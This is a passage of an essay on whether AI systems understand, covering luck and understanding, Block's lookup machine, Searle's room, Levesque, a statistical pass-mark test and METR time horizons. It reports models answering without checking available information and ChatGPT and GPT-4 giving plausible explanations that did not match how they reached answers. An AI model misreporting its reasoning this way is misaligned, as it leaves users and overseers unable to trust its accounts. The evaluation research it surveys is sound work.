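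One reply is to classify processes as ordinary people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had arrived at them. Participants tended to choose the same verbs, and the more reliable they thought a process was, the more justified they tended to find the belief. This approach may work for seeing and remembering, but people have no equally settled words for what a language model does when it answers.

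Jack Lyons proposes classifying a process by the complete algorithm that the mind runs, together with conditions that affect it, such as the lighting. That makes the classification much more definite, but a system's overall accuracy would then not be enough to judge how reliable a particular answer is. We would also have to know how the system produced that answer.

Goldman thinks the demand for a precise type is excessive. His example is Geraldine, who sinks more than 80 percent of her basketball shots with roughly the same technique. Her friend Henry can see that the technique is reliable, though he can't describe it in detail. This is a fair point about everyday judgements of reliability, and people can judge a program in the same way. But if Geraldine moves much further from the hoop, Henry needs to see more shots or know more about how she throws.

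### Can understanding be lucky?

Jonathan Kvanvig thinks a person can understand something by luck, even though luck can prevent a true belief from being knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, describes Kvanvig's example of a reader who learns from a history book why the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America. Her book is accurate, but most books on the subject are full of errors, and she could easily have picked one of those. Kvanvig concludes that she understands the Comanches' dominance without knowing the facts about it. For him, understanding depends on whether her beliefs are true and whether she sees how they explain one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), he later extended this view to a reader whose book is wrong throughout but whose dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth.

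Grimm replies that Kvanvig fails to distinguish a bad source from a bad environment. If the author invented everything and it all happened to be true, the reader neither knows nor understands why the Comanches dominated the plains. If the author is an expert and only the other books are bad, perhaps the reader does understand, but then Grimm thinks she also knows. He borrows an example from John Hawthorne, in which six children each pick a book at random and look up the capital of Austria. Only one book has the right answer. Asked which child knows the capital, people tend to choose the one who read "Vienna", despite the luck. Grimm suggests they would be much less willing to do so if the books' authors had used a Ouija board.

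Grimm also has a case that resembles Russell's clock. A blacksmith heats his anvil so that a chestnut on it will burst, and times his hammer to graze the chestnut at that moment. One day he forgets to heat the anvil, and the hammer does shatter the chestnut. Becky, who is passing, concludes that the hammer did it. She is right, but on any other day she would have concluded the same and been wrong. Grimm denies that she understands why the chestnut shattered.

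Pritchard takes a position between the two. He holds that understanding is incompatible with the luck in Gettier's cases, as when a story meant to deceive someone happens to be true. But he thinks it is compatible with environmental luck, where someone relies on a good source surrounded by bad ones. Suppose someone's house burns down because of faulty wiring, and she happens to ask the only person who will tell her so. On his view, she can understand why it burned down, though she does not know why. Pritchard reaches a similar conclusion about someone who uses a working instrument that could very easily have been faulty without her noticing.

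Grimm is convincing about bad sources. The case of a good source among bad ones is less clear, and he admits that people's verdicts change when a story draws more attention to the luck. If the reader has just believed 20 other books full of lies, for instance, people become reluctant to credit her with either knowledge or understanding. Studies of ordinary people's judgements give only mixed support to the idea that understanding is compatible with luck.

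Even Kvanvig does not think a lucky answer is enough. The reader in his example was lucky in how she acquired her beliefs, but she has many true ones and sees how they fit together, whereas Russell's man has one true belief and no such connections. For machines, the dispute would concern a system that had acquired an accurate internal model of its domain by luck. Queloz and Beckmann require that a model's internal parts correspond to the domain "not by accident", which puts them closer to Grimm. On Kvanvig's view, how the system acquired its internal model might not matter.

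### What a single question can test

Alison Hills calls the psychological side of understanding why something is so "cognitive control". In her example, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone accepts on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. That person may have only a dim idea of how the reason supports the conclusion. To understand, they must also be able to use the connection, for instance to draw inferences.

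Hills spells this out as a list of abilities. Suppose a refrigerator has stopped working because someone unplugged it. A person who understands why it stopped can usually:

- follow someone else's explanation of why it stopped;
- explain it in her own words;
- conclude, from the fact that it is unplugged, that it will stop;
- draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, such as that a freezer will stop if its fuse blows;
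- give the right explanation when she hears that the refrigerator has stopped;
- give the right explanation in a similar case, such as that of the freezer.

A question with one accepted answer can test whether she predicts that the unplugged refrigerator will stop, or picks the right cause from several. But she may have memorised or guessed the answer. Questions about the freezer that are new to her are better evidence, though it takes several to show an ability. Her ability to follow an explanation or give her own is harder to score, because there are many good ways to explain something and someone has to judge the result. A correct choice does not show that ability, since a system can choose the right action and explain it wrongly.

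### One prompt, two hidden worlds

A score doesn't show whether a correct answer was lucky. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) separates lucky answers from the rest with tasks in which the system lacks enough information to answer but can get it. Each task presents a table of five candidates and a rule for deciding which of them qualify. One entry is missing, and the instructions specify that missing means unknown, not false. The system can look up the missing entry with a single tool call. It must then either name the only candidate who qualifies or answer that the table does not establish one.

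In one task, a candidate needed three entries marked "yes" to qualify. Lucas had all three. Emma had two, and her third entry was missing. The model inferred that if the missing entry was "yes", two candidates would qualify. It then excluded Emma because it could not confirm the entry, and named Lucas without checking.

Each prompt fits two hidden worlds, and the model receives the same text in both. If Emma's missing entry is "no", Lucas is the right answer, and if it is "yes", more than one candidate qualifies. A separate program tries every permitted value of the missing entry, and if the correct answer changes, it classes any candidate the model names without a check as unsupported. The program doesn't need the entry's real value or access to the model's internal activity.

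Bronder ran 64 such cases on Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. In 21 cases, the model named a candidate without support, and 10 of those answers were wrong and 11 were right by accident. The model was therefore right in 54 cases (84 percent), but the evidence supported only 43 of its answers (67 percent). When the program looked up the missing entry for each of the 21 unsupported answers and gave the model the result, the model corrected all 10 errors and kept the 11 answers that were already right.

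The 84 percent depends on how often each world occurs. A system that always named the remaining candidate without checking would be much like the clock that stopped at eight. It would be right half the time if the two worlds were equally common, and 95 percent of the time if the missing entry were harmless in 95 percent of cases.

In a larger experiment with the same model, 33 of 512 responses were unsupported. Bronder restarted each of the 33 from the point where the model had answered and varied one character in the tool's reply. The model withdrew all 33 answers when the reply counted against them and kept all 33 when the reply supported them or contained no information, so the information caused the withdrawals, not the extra turn.

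The unsupported answers came from 31 prompt templates. Each was run twice with different random sampling, and 29 of them produced an unsupported answer on only one run. This makes it hard to say whether a checked answer to such a prompt is safe. It is safe if the method is "answer after looking up the entry", but not if the method is "ask this model once", because the model could easily have guessed. The generality problem therefore affects safety as well as reliability.

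These results cover one version of one model on two kinds of artificial task, so they do not show how often language models guess in ordinary use. Gemma 4, a Google model, used the tool in all 512 first responses and never gave an unsupported answer. However, Bronder ran it with the sampling settings he had used for Qwen, not the ones Google recommends. Bronder is the paper's only author and has not made the raw data public. He also reports that AI systems did much of the research and that one drafted the manuscript. Other researchers would need to repeat the experiment before the exact numbers could be given much weight.

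The design is useful whatever the results, because it can detect a lucky answer without examining the system's internals. But a system can give supported answers without understanding the task. A programmer could write a few lines of code that always looked up the missing entry and then applied the rule, and all its answers would be both correct and supported.

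## A lookup table that gives every right answer

A system can give a well-supported answer to every question it has been asked and still fail on the next one. Suppose instead that a system would correctly answer any question in its domain, including questions nobody has asked. Luck or a convenient choice of questions could not explain its success, so anyone who still denied that it understood the subject would have to object to how it produced its answers.

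### Turing's test

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and in 1950 he proposed a game as a test in its place. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked whether a computer could play the man's part satisfactorily, with a human as the other player.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, points out that Turing also described a version of his test with only one candidate, as in most conversations with language models. Turing compared it to an oral examination, which shows whether someone really understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the candidate's sonnet begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. It is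 hard to see how a candidate that had only memorised answers could keep giving replies like that to questions it had never heard.

Turing accepted that a machine might think, but so differently from a person that it would lose the imitation game. He claimed only that this possibility need not worry anyone if a machine played the game well. So he treated success as enough for thinking, or for whatever should replace that vague idea, but did not treat failure as proof that a machine wasn't thinking.

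### Block's machine

One weakness of Turing's test is that its result depends on the judge. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes ELIZA, a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning people's remarks into questions. One version took only 200 lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A stricter judge might fail an intelligent machine because its style was odd.

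Block therefore improves the test before he attacks it. His version defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. The definition covers everything an interrogator might have typed, so a machine can't satisfy it just because the interrogator happened to ask easy questions. Because it concerns a capacity, it also includes people who could respond sensibly but are paralysed or don't want to talk.

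Block then describes a machine that satisfies this definition. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this for an hour.

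The machine would do much better than a box of clocks and calendars, because its answers change correctly with whatever the interrogator tells it. If the interrogator says the clocks went forward last night and then asks how long the night was, the machine will allow for the missing hour, because the programmers have stored a conversation in which Aunt Bertha does so.

Block's argument runs as follows:

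1. If the improved definition is correct, anything that can respond sensibly to every possible sequence of remarks is intelligent.
2. The machine can respond sensibly to every possible sequence of remarks.
3. The machine is not intelligent. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
4. So the definition is wrong, and the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence.
5. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it.

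A defender of the accuracy criterion will reject the third step. If understanding means answering well across a domain, she can insist that the machine understands, however strange that sounds. Block replies that we already refuse people credit in similar cases. In one of his examples, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Spectators who take him for a genius will change their minds when they learn his method. Similarly, if the machine makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

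The chess example is convincing about who deserves the credit, but it may suggest the wrong reason for denying that the machine is intelligent. Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its list of conversations had arisen by cosmic accident, with no programmers to credit. It is unintelligent because it only matches sentences against a list and reads out the next one.

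Block's argument excludes very little. He imagines Martians who behave as people do but whose minds work quite differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He admits he can't say much about what intelligent processing requires, beyond a certain "richness" that his machine lacks. So someone could accept his argument and still reject Moore's requirement that a system's representations resemble a person's, or Queloz and Beckmann's requirement of sound circuitry.

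### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle published a more famous argument a year before Block's. He imagines being alone in a room with a large book of instructions while people outside pass him messages in Chinese. He follows the instructions to copy out characters in reply, and Chinese speakers can't distinguish his replies from a native speaker's, even though he understands no Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he concludes that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but could not produce real understanding.

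Searle's book could contain any program, from Block's list of conversations to a detailed simulation of how a Chinese speaker reasons, and Searle would draw the same conclusion. Block objects only to certain kinds of program, and he believes that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent. This difference matters for the study of language models, because on Block's view a discovery about the program a model runs might be enough to show that it understands, while on Searle's view no such discovery could be.

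Many computer scientists object that the man is only one part of the system, and that the man and the book together understand Chinese. Searle replies that if the man memorised the book and threw it away, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

### Counting the entries

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Hector Levesque argues that whether the man in Searle's Chinese room would learn Chinese depends on the book he memorises. Someone who memorised a good Chinese course for English speakers would end up knowing Chinese. Levesque believes that any book that produced fluent conversation would leave its reader knowing the language, but nobody knows what such a book would contain, so his version of the thought experiment uses addition instead of conversation.

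In Levesque's Summation Room, a person who can't add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and looks up the sum in a book, Book A. The book has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on through twenty levels. The sum is printed at the end of each path, so the person only has to find the right place and copy it out. Levesque agrees with Searle that this person is not adding.

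But Book A would need

(10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰

entries. On Levesque's rough figure of 10¹⁰⁰ atoms in the universe, each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ numbers. The twenty numbers themselves fit easily on a page.

Book B is short enough to memorise. It begins with a ten-by-ten table that gives the sum of any two digits. The reader uses this table to add a digit to a three-digit number. To add 7 to 158, for example, she looks up 7 and 8 and finds 15, writes the 5, looks up 1 and 5 to get 6, and then deals with the hundreds in the same way, which gives 165. She adds all twenty digits in the right-hand column this way, writes down the last digit of the total and carries the rest to the next column. The calculation uses the table 600 times. Levesque claims that someone who has memorised Book B can really add, even if she has never heard of addition and doesn't know that she is doing it.

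He is probably right about that. But a child who understands multiplication can explain why 8 × 7 equals 7 × 8, and Book B would not enable its reader to explain why the order of the twenty numbers doesn't affect their sum. She has a correct method, which is part of what people usually mean by understanding addition, and we could find out whether she has the rest by asking her other questions.

Making Book A smaller puts more arithmetic into the procedure for using it. If the reader first sorts the numbers by size, the book needs only one entry for each set of numbers, or about 4 × 10¹⁸¹ entries. That is still far too many, and the shortcut works only because the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum. Levesque considers storing the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes 10²⁰ entries. To add twenty numbers with that table, the reader would have to combine the results one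 after another and carry whenever a total ran past ten digits, which is column addition with very wide columns. Still, a system can add without doing it as children learn to at school, and researchers have found neural networks that use quite different methods.

So correct behaviour across a large enough domain is evidence about the mechanism, because no physical system has room to store every answer. Levesque goes further and concludes that nothing could produce the behaviour without the appropriate mental qualities. Even if he is right, the behaviour could be evidence of understanding without being what understanding consists in, just as smoke is evidence of fire. Levesque grants that anyone who had Book A could produce every sum without knowing how to add, which is essentially Block's third step applied to arithmetic. In *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014), he argues that what matters to the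 science of AI is intelligent behaviour itself, what it depends on and how a system can achieve it, rather than a good imitation of it.

Block had already estimated, on assumptions he calls arbitrary, that his machine would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored strings for an hour's conversation. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. If a definition of "life" implied that paper clips were alive, people could reject it without waiting for a better one. His answer succeeds if the accuracy criterion is meant to say what understanding is, but not against the more modest view that good answers are all we can ask of the systems we actually meet, since none of them could be Block's machine.

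### A table with room for some of the answers

Real systems are also allowed to make mistakes, but this makes lookup hardly any easier when the lists are random. A table that gave the right sum for 95 percent of Levesque's lists and omitted the rest would still need 9.5 × 10¹⁹⁹ entries. A language model with a trillion numerical settings, each stored in 16 bits, could hold about 400 billion 40-bit sums if it used every setting to store them. That would cover roughly 4 in every 10¹⁸⁹ possible lists, so if such a model added 95 percent of random lists correctly, it could not be looking up the totals.

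The argument is much weaker when the domain is small. The numbers from 0 to 999 form only a million ordered pairs, and a phone can store all their sums. A perfect score on those sums is therefore weak evidence that a system adds rather than looks up the answers.

A high score is also weaker evidence about the mechanism when people keep asking the same things. If a million questions make up 95 percent of what a system's users ask, a table with a million entries will score 95 percent, however large the domain. That table needs only a few megabytes, whereas a table for random lists would need more storage than the universe could hold. How much we can infer about the mechanism from a high score therefore depends on how examiners choose the questions.

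Besides his complete table, Block describes a more realistic way to pass a test without understanding. He observes that people in a long test get bored, misread sentences and ramble, so a machine that aimed only to do as well as most people would need far less than the table. It might combine a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. Such a machine would make mistakes, but so would people. A system that is right most of the time might likewise owe most of its success to familiar questions and a few tricks. Asking it unfamiliar questions that are hard to dodge would help settle whether it does.

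### The case for judging by behaviour

Daniel Dennett objected to an early version of Block's argument at a conference in 1978. He accepted the improved definition but added that the system must produce its sensible responses without its search growing exponentially. If an interrogator can make ten different remarks at each turn, every extra turn multiplies the number of conversations to store by ten. A table therefore becomes impractically large as the conversation gets longer, and Dennett's condition is meant to exclude it.

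Block replies that Dennett's condition gives him what he wanted, since it makes intelligence depend on what goes on inside the machine. He is right about the definition, but the concession is small because the condition allows almost any kind of processing. An examiner could also enforce a version of it by limiting the machine's size, without looking inside.

Block also asks whether the system must avoid the explosion completely or only put it off for long enough. The strict reading might exclude people, since human minds may only put it off, while the looser one might admit a compact version of his machine. To show that limiting growth isn't enough, he imagines a computer that predicts what someone will type by calculating the movement of every particle in that person's body. It could run for a decade on the same equipment it needs for an hour. Block thinks it would imitate the person's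 thought without thinking, but he concedes he has not fully argued for this. The example is much less persuasive than the lookup table, because the computer works out each reply from a detailed model of someone who understands the question.

Rapaport defends judging understanding by behaviour. We credit other people with understanding because of what they say and do, without first checking their neurons. He compares the judge of a conversation to the judge of a cooking competition, who responds to the dishes and has no independent measure of cooking ability. When someone objects that a language model only predicts the next word, Rapaport answers that he is only firing neurons, and that by doing so he is also writing an essay. If a system met all the standards of an expert judge by "donkey work", he would accept that the donkey work was sufficient.

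He also draws on Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means explaining and predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. People do this with one another, and Rapaport thinks they have to do it with language models in ordinary use, since they can't work with the underlying statistics. But being able to predict a system this way is not a reason to believe everything it produces. Dennett distinguished friendly conversation from aggressive probing and warned that people would overestimate what machines understand. Rapaport agrees, and he thinks language models have won over the general public but would not convince a suspicious expert. He urges judges to err on the side of disbelief.

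Rapaport's reasons for failing the models don't fit well with his defence of judging intelligence by behaviour. Several of the 18 things he says intelligence may require concern a system's internal workings. He writes, for example, that models seem to make inferences but don't use a reasoning module, and seem to have knowledge of the world but have no explicit system for representing it. If only output counts, seeming to infer correctly in every case that a suspicious expert can devise should be enough. Other items, such as making and carrying out plans, can show up in behaviour, but Rapaport acknowledges that models improve almost daily and may already do some of what he says they can't.

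Rapaport's defence works best as an account of the evidence an ordinary user has. It works less well for someone who must decide how far to trust a system on questions she hasn't asked yet. Even an expert judge who probes for weaknesses sees only a sample of the answers, and two systems that have done equally well so far may differ on the next question.

### The case for looking inside

Grzankowski thinks the usual psychological tests were never designed for language models. When a child passes one, we can reasonably infer that something like an adult's thinking produced the answer, because we know that children's brains resemble adults' and have the same evolutionary origin. Similar knowledge supports some conclusions about crows. A language model is trained very differently, on a vast amount of internet text, and has no such resemblance to support the inference. He grants that machines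 might be intelligent in an unfamiliar way, but thinks a test that is good enough for humans isn't necessarily good enough for them.

Grzankowski also distinguishes two ways a system might only mimic understanding. It might follow a fixed script, as Block's machine does, or it might be flexible but insensitive to what its words mean. He illustrates the second with Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's story about an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two castaways. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in their messages, cuts the cable and begins to reply in their place. It has no script, but it doesn't know what words like "coconut" mean.

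Grzankowski therefore wants evidence that a system processes symbols because of what they mean. He takes his account of this from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a state in an animal's brain reliably occurs when fruit is overhead, and the animal learns to reach up in that state because doing so gets it food. The state then represents fruit, and what it represents helps explain why the animal reaches. If training gives a network internal states that work this way, Grzankowski would count them as a spark of intelligence. Researchers can find out whether a network has such states only by examining its internal activity.

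One of Grzankowski's examples concerns GPT-2 Small, an early language model with about 117 million parameters. The model is given a sentence that says John and Mary went shopping and breaks off just before naming the person John gave some milk to. The model supplies "Mary", as a person would. Wang and colleagues identified the part of the network responsible. Roughly, it finds the names in the sentence, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Grzankowski expects a competent speaker to rely on something more like the information that John is the giver and that people don't usually give things to themselves. He concludes that the model got the right answer by a "dumb process".

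That seems fair, but it does not show that testing from outside is the wrong method. Suppose a program followed only this rule, and someone gave it the text "John was ill and Mary had gone home. The nurse felt John's forehead and gave the medicine to". It would answer "Mary", so one well-chosen question would expose it. Outside testing also worked in Grzankowski's own account of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Investigators changed who asked the questions and whether that person knew the answer, and they discovered that the horse was picking up unintended cues from people without having to look inside the horse.

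Grzankowski needs something like Block's machine to find two systems that no outside test could tell apart, and no system with finite storage could hold a complete table for a domain as large as conversation. A real system that relies on a dumb process will usually go wrong somewhere, but a tester has to know where to look. Someone who had never seen the rule in GPT-2 Small might try thousands of sentences about John and Mary at the shops, get the right name every time, and never think to try the example with the nurse.

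## An examination with a pass mark

A tester who does not know where a system goes wrong can ask it enough randomly chosen questions that she is unlikely to miss a common weakness. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) uses this idea to turn the accuracy criterion into an exact definition with a practical test.

### The definition

People never simply understand. They understand arithmetic, or magnetism, or Buddhism. Leyton-Brown and Shoham therefore begin by specifying the subject, in four parts:

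- a set of questions;
- a probability distribution, which gives how often each question comes up;
- a set of possible answers, which includes "I don't know";
- a scoring function, which gives each answer to each question a mark from 0 to 1.

They call an answer "ridiculous" if it scores exactly 0. A system understands the subject if and only if it meets two conditions:

Σ p(q) × S(q, answer to q) ≥ pass mark

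probability of a ridiculous answer ≤ limit

Here p(q) is again the proportion of questions that are q, and S is the mark. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest a pass mark of about 0.7 and a limit on ridiculous answers of about 0.001, or one in a thousand.

The first condition is the formula for accuracy, except that it allows partial marks. The second matters a lot for a system that is right 95 percent of the time. If every mistake scored 0, 5 percent of its answers would count as ridiculous and it would fail, so the examiner has to give ordinary mistakes partial marks. If she gives them 0.2, a program that gets 95 percent of cases right and makes only ordinary mistakes on the rest averages 0.96 and passes. If one in ten of its mistakes is ridiculous, the average drops only to 0.959, but the program fails because 0.5 percent of its answers are ridiculous, which is five times the limit.

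The clocks give a less comfortable result. Suppose an error of more than two hours is ridiculous. The clock that sticks at 12:59 every afternoon is never more than 72 minutes out, so it meets both conditions. The clock with the random display fault is more than two hours out on about 4 percent of glances, so it fails, although it keeps perfect time and its owner can nearly always get the right time from three quick readings. (Neither clock would count as understanding time, because Leyton-Brown and Shoham intend the definition for natural subjects, not for a single question.)

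The mark for "I don't know" depends on the question. It should be very low for someone asked what 1 + 1 is, and high for someone asked whether P = NP, an unsolved problem about what computers can calculate quickly.

The more lenient rule allows some ridiculous answers, partly because we still credit people with understanding when they do well and very occasionally say something absurd. Also, no finite test could distinguish a system that is never ridiculous from one that is ridiculous once in a trillion questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham add that the language models of their day were ridiculous often enough to fail even this rule.

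### How many questions to ask

Suppose the examiner wants to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one answer in a thousand is ridiculous. If the true rate were one in a thousand or higher, the chance of getting through n random questions without a ridiculous answer would be at most 0.999ⁿ. She needs this to be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

She has to ask about 3,000 questions and hear nothing ridiculous.

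Many systems that deserve to pass won't manage this. A system that gives ridiculous answers at a true rate of one in two thousand, half the limit, would get through 2,995 questions without one only 22 percent of the time. But a single ridiculous answer isn't enough to fail it, because Leyton-Brown and Shoham's procedure can also end without a conclusion, in which case the examiner asks more questions. By their calculations, she could still be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in a thousand after three ridiculous answers in 10,000.

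For the average score she can use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. If marks run from 0 to 1, the chance that the average on n random questions differs from the true average by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To be 95 percent confident of coming within two percentage points, she needs

n ≥ ln 40 / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 4,611

or about 4,600 questions. That covers the worst case. If she marks answers simply right or wrong and the score is close to 95 percent, the usual statistical approximation gives about 460.

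Leyton-Brown and Shoham instead use Chernoff's bound, which is much tighter when a rate is close to 0 or 1. (Their appendix omits a factor of 2 from Hoeffding's formula, which makes his method seem to need twice as many questions as it does, but this does not affect the tests they recommend.) With Chernoff's bound, an average of 0.9 on only 100 questions gives 95 percent confidence that the true average is above 0.81, well over their pass mark. Their rule of thumb is 1,000 questions to test the average and 10,000 to rule out ridiculous answers.

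No school could set an examination that long. A company could set one for a program, but marking 10,000 answers at 10 dollars each costs 100,000 dollars, and the company has to pay again whenever it retrains the model. The calculations also assume that the examiner draws her questions independently from the distribution she cares about. A benchmark of 10,000 questions that its compilers happened to find online doesn't justify the same confidence about the subject as a whole.

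### What an explanation is worth

Teachers often add "explain your answer" to a question, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate how many questions this could save. For them, an explanation is an unambiguous procedure, such as a piece of code, an equation or a search in a particular table, that could also answer many similar questions. If a student shows a correct method for multiplying, the examiner can give her credit for products she was never asked to work out.

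In their example, half the questions in a subject are about multiplication and half are about literature. The system supplies its procedure for multiplication, so the examiner then asks only about literature. Uncertainty about the literature mark affects only half of the overall average, so the margin of error is halved. Without the explanation, she would have needed about four times as many questions for the same margin, and about twice as many for the same assurance about ridiculous answers.

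This relies on two assumptions, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge: the system really used the procedure it described, and it would apply that procedure reliably to every question the procedure covers. Their appendix shows why an examiner should be careful. In November 2023 they asked ChatGPT which of two events started first, and it gave wrong answers with convincing but worthless explanations. As Ananya reports in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Nouha Dziri and colleagues asked GPT-4 and two earlier models to multiply numbers and checked each intermediate step. Sometimes the final answer was right even though the steps leading to it were completely wrong.

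Those models are old, but the examiner has the same difficulty with any system. She could ask it 3,000 multiplication questions to check that it follows its stated method on all but one in a thousand products, but then its explanation would have saved her very little work. She could examine the system's internal activity, though Leyton-Brown and Shoham think this adds nothing useful to what she learns from its answers. She could also have it write the method as a computer program and run that program on every later question. This would solve the problem, but the program would be doing the multiplication instead of the system.

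### The examiner's choices

An obvious objection is that the examiner decides the result. She chooses the questions, how often each one comes up, the pass mark and which mistakes count as ridiculous. If she raises the pass mark from 0.94 to 0.96, a program that averages 0.95 no longer counts as understanding medicine.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept that standards vary. We expect less of a tenth-grader who understands arithmetic than of a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They allow the distribution to reflect how common, important or difficult the questions are. The questions should cover a natural subject and include natural rewordings of one another, but Leyton-Brown and Shoham take the set as given and don't specify how to draw it up.

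This is a reasonable answer about the pass mark. A driving test needs one too, and nobody thinks that a particular number of faults separates people who can drive from people who can't. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) set no threshold in *CLEAR* because they think one would be hard to pin down. Instead, they ask how a system would behave if it understood causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. It should do better than guessing, cope with different forms of question, make use of definitions, and not do better on a task than on the simpler tasks it depends on. The best of their six models, GPT-4, was right 60.5 percent of the time. The accuracy of three others varied by more than 35 percentage points with the form of the question, and most of the six often did better on a task than on one it depended on. An average score would not reveal this last pattern, which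 would seem very odd in a person.

The choice of distribution is a more serious problem than the pass mark. Suppose one patient in 2,000 has a certain disorder, and a program gives ridiculous advice about every patient who has it. If the program does well on everyone else, it passes, because its rate of ridiculous answers is half the limit. The examiner can prevent this by giving the disorder more weight, but only if she already suspects that the program has trouble with it.

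A lookup table can also pass if its million stored answers cover 95 percent of the questions people ask and it answers "I don't know" to the rest. As long as "I don't know" always earns some credit, the table never gives a ridiculous answer. Leyton-Brown and Shoham could reply that the examiner chose a poor distribution of questions, or they could accept that the table understands.

Their philosophy seems to favour accepting it. They follow Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing is our idea of its practical effects, and they conclude that if all of a system's behaviour fits the claim that it understands, we should accept the claim. They think the rival accounts, based on internal representations or links to things in the world, are too vague to apply rigorously. But not all of the table's behaviour fits the claim. It can do nothing with questions outside its million, though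 this barely affects its average because people rarely ask them. A pragmatist can object to this failure without looking inside the table.

### Twenty steps in a row

Many tasks take several steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If a program gets each step right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets twenty steps right in a row is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36 percent. It is more likely than not to have made a mistake by the fourteenth step. To complete twenty steps 95 percent of the time, it would have to get each one right about 99.7 percent of the time.

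Suppose the program detects 80 percent of its errors and retries each of those steps once, with the usual 95 percent chance of success. Its success rate per step rises to 98.8 percent, and it now completes all twenty steps 79 percent of the time. So two programs with the same accuracy on single questions can differ greatly on long tasks if only one checks its work.

The calculation fails when the errors are not independent. A program that always gets one kind of step wrong will fail every task that includes it, but may complete much longer tasks that do not.

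### Success at 50 and 80 percent

METR, an organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert, not the time the model runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of a task. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success, and its 80 percent horizon is defined the same way.

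A model's 50 percent and 80 percent horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model from 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The commentator Naam puts that model's 80 percent horizon at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

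Compounding explains only part of the gap. If Claude Opus 4.5 had been equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work, a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes would have meant an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes. The actual figure was 27 minutes, which suggests that some fairly short tasks were hard for it for reasons other than their length. METR reports something similar about GPT-5, whose 50 percent horizon was around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would have made no difference on most of them.

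Someone who wants to rely on a model might prefer to know its 99 percent horizon. METR does not publish one because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be much more sensitive to broken tasks and choices of method. For example, if Claude Opus 4.5 made mistakes at a constant rate and succeeded half the time on 289-minute tasks, its 99 percent horizon would be about 4 minutes. Fitting the type of curve METR uses, which is logistic in the logarithm of task length, to the two published points and extending it gives about 7 seconds.

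The estimates for the strongest models are uncertain even at 50 percent. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used for these figures, and Metavert reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ended.

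METR published new results in November 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in their title that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal doesn't mention the success rate behind that figure, which is a large omission because the 50 percent horizon was about four times as long as the 80 percent horizon for Claude Mythos Preview and more than ten times as long for Claude Opus 4.5.

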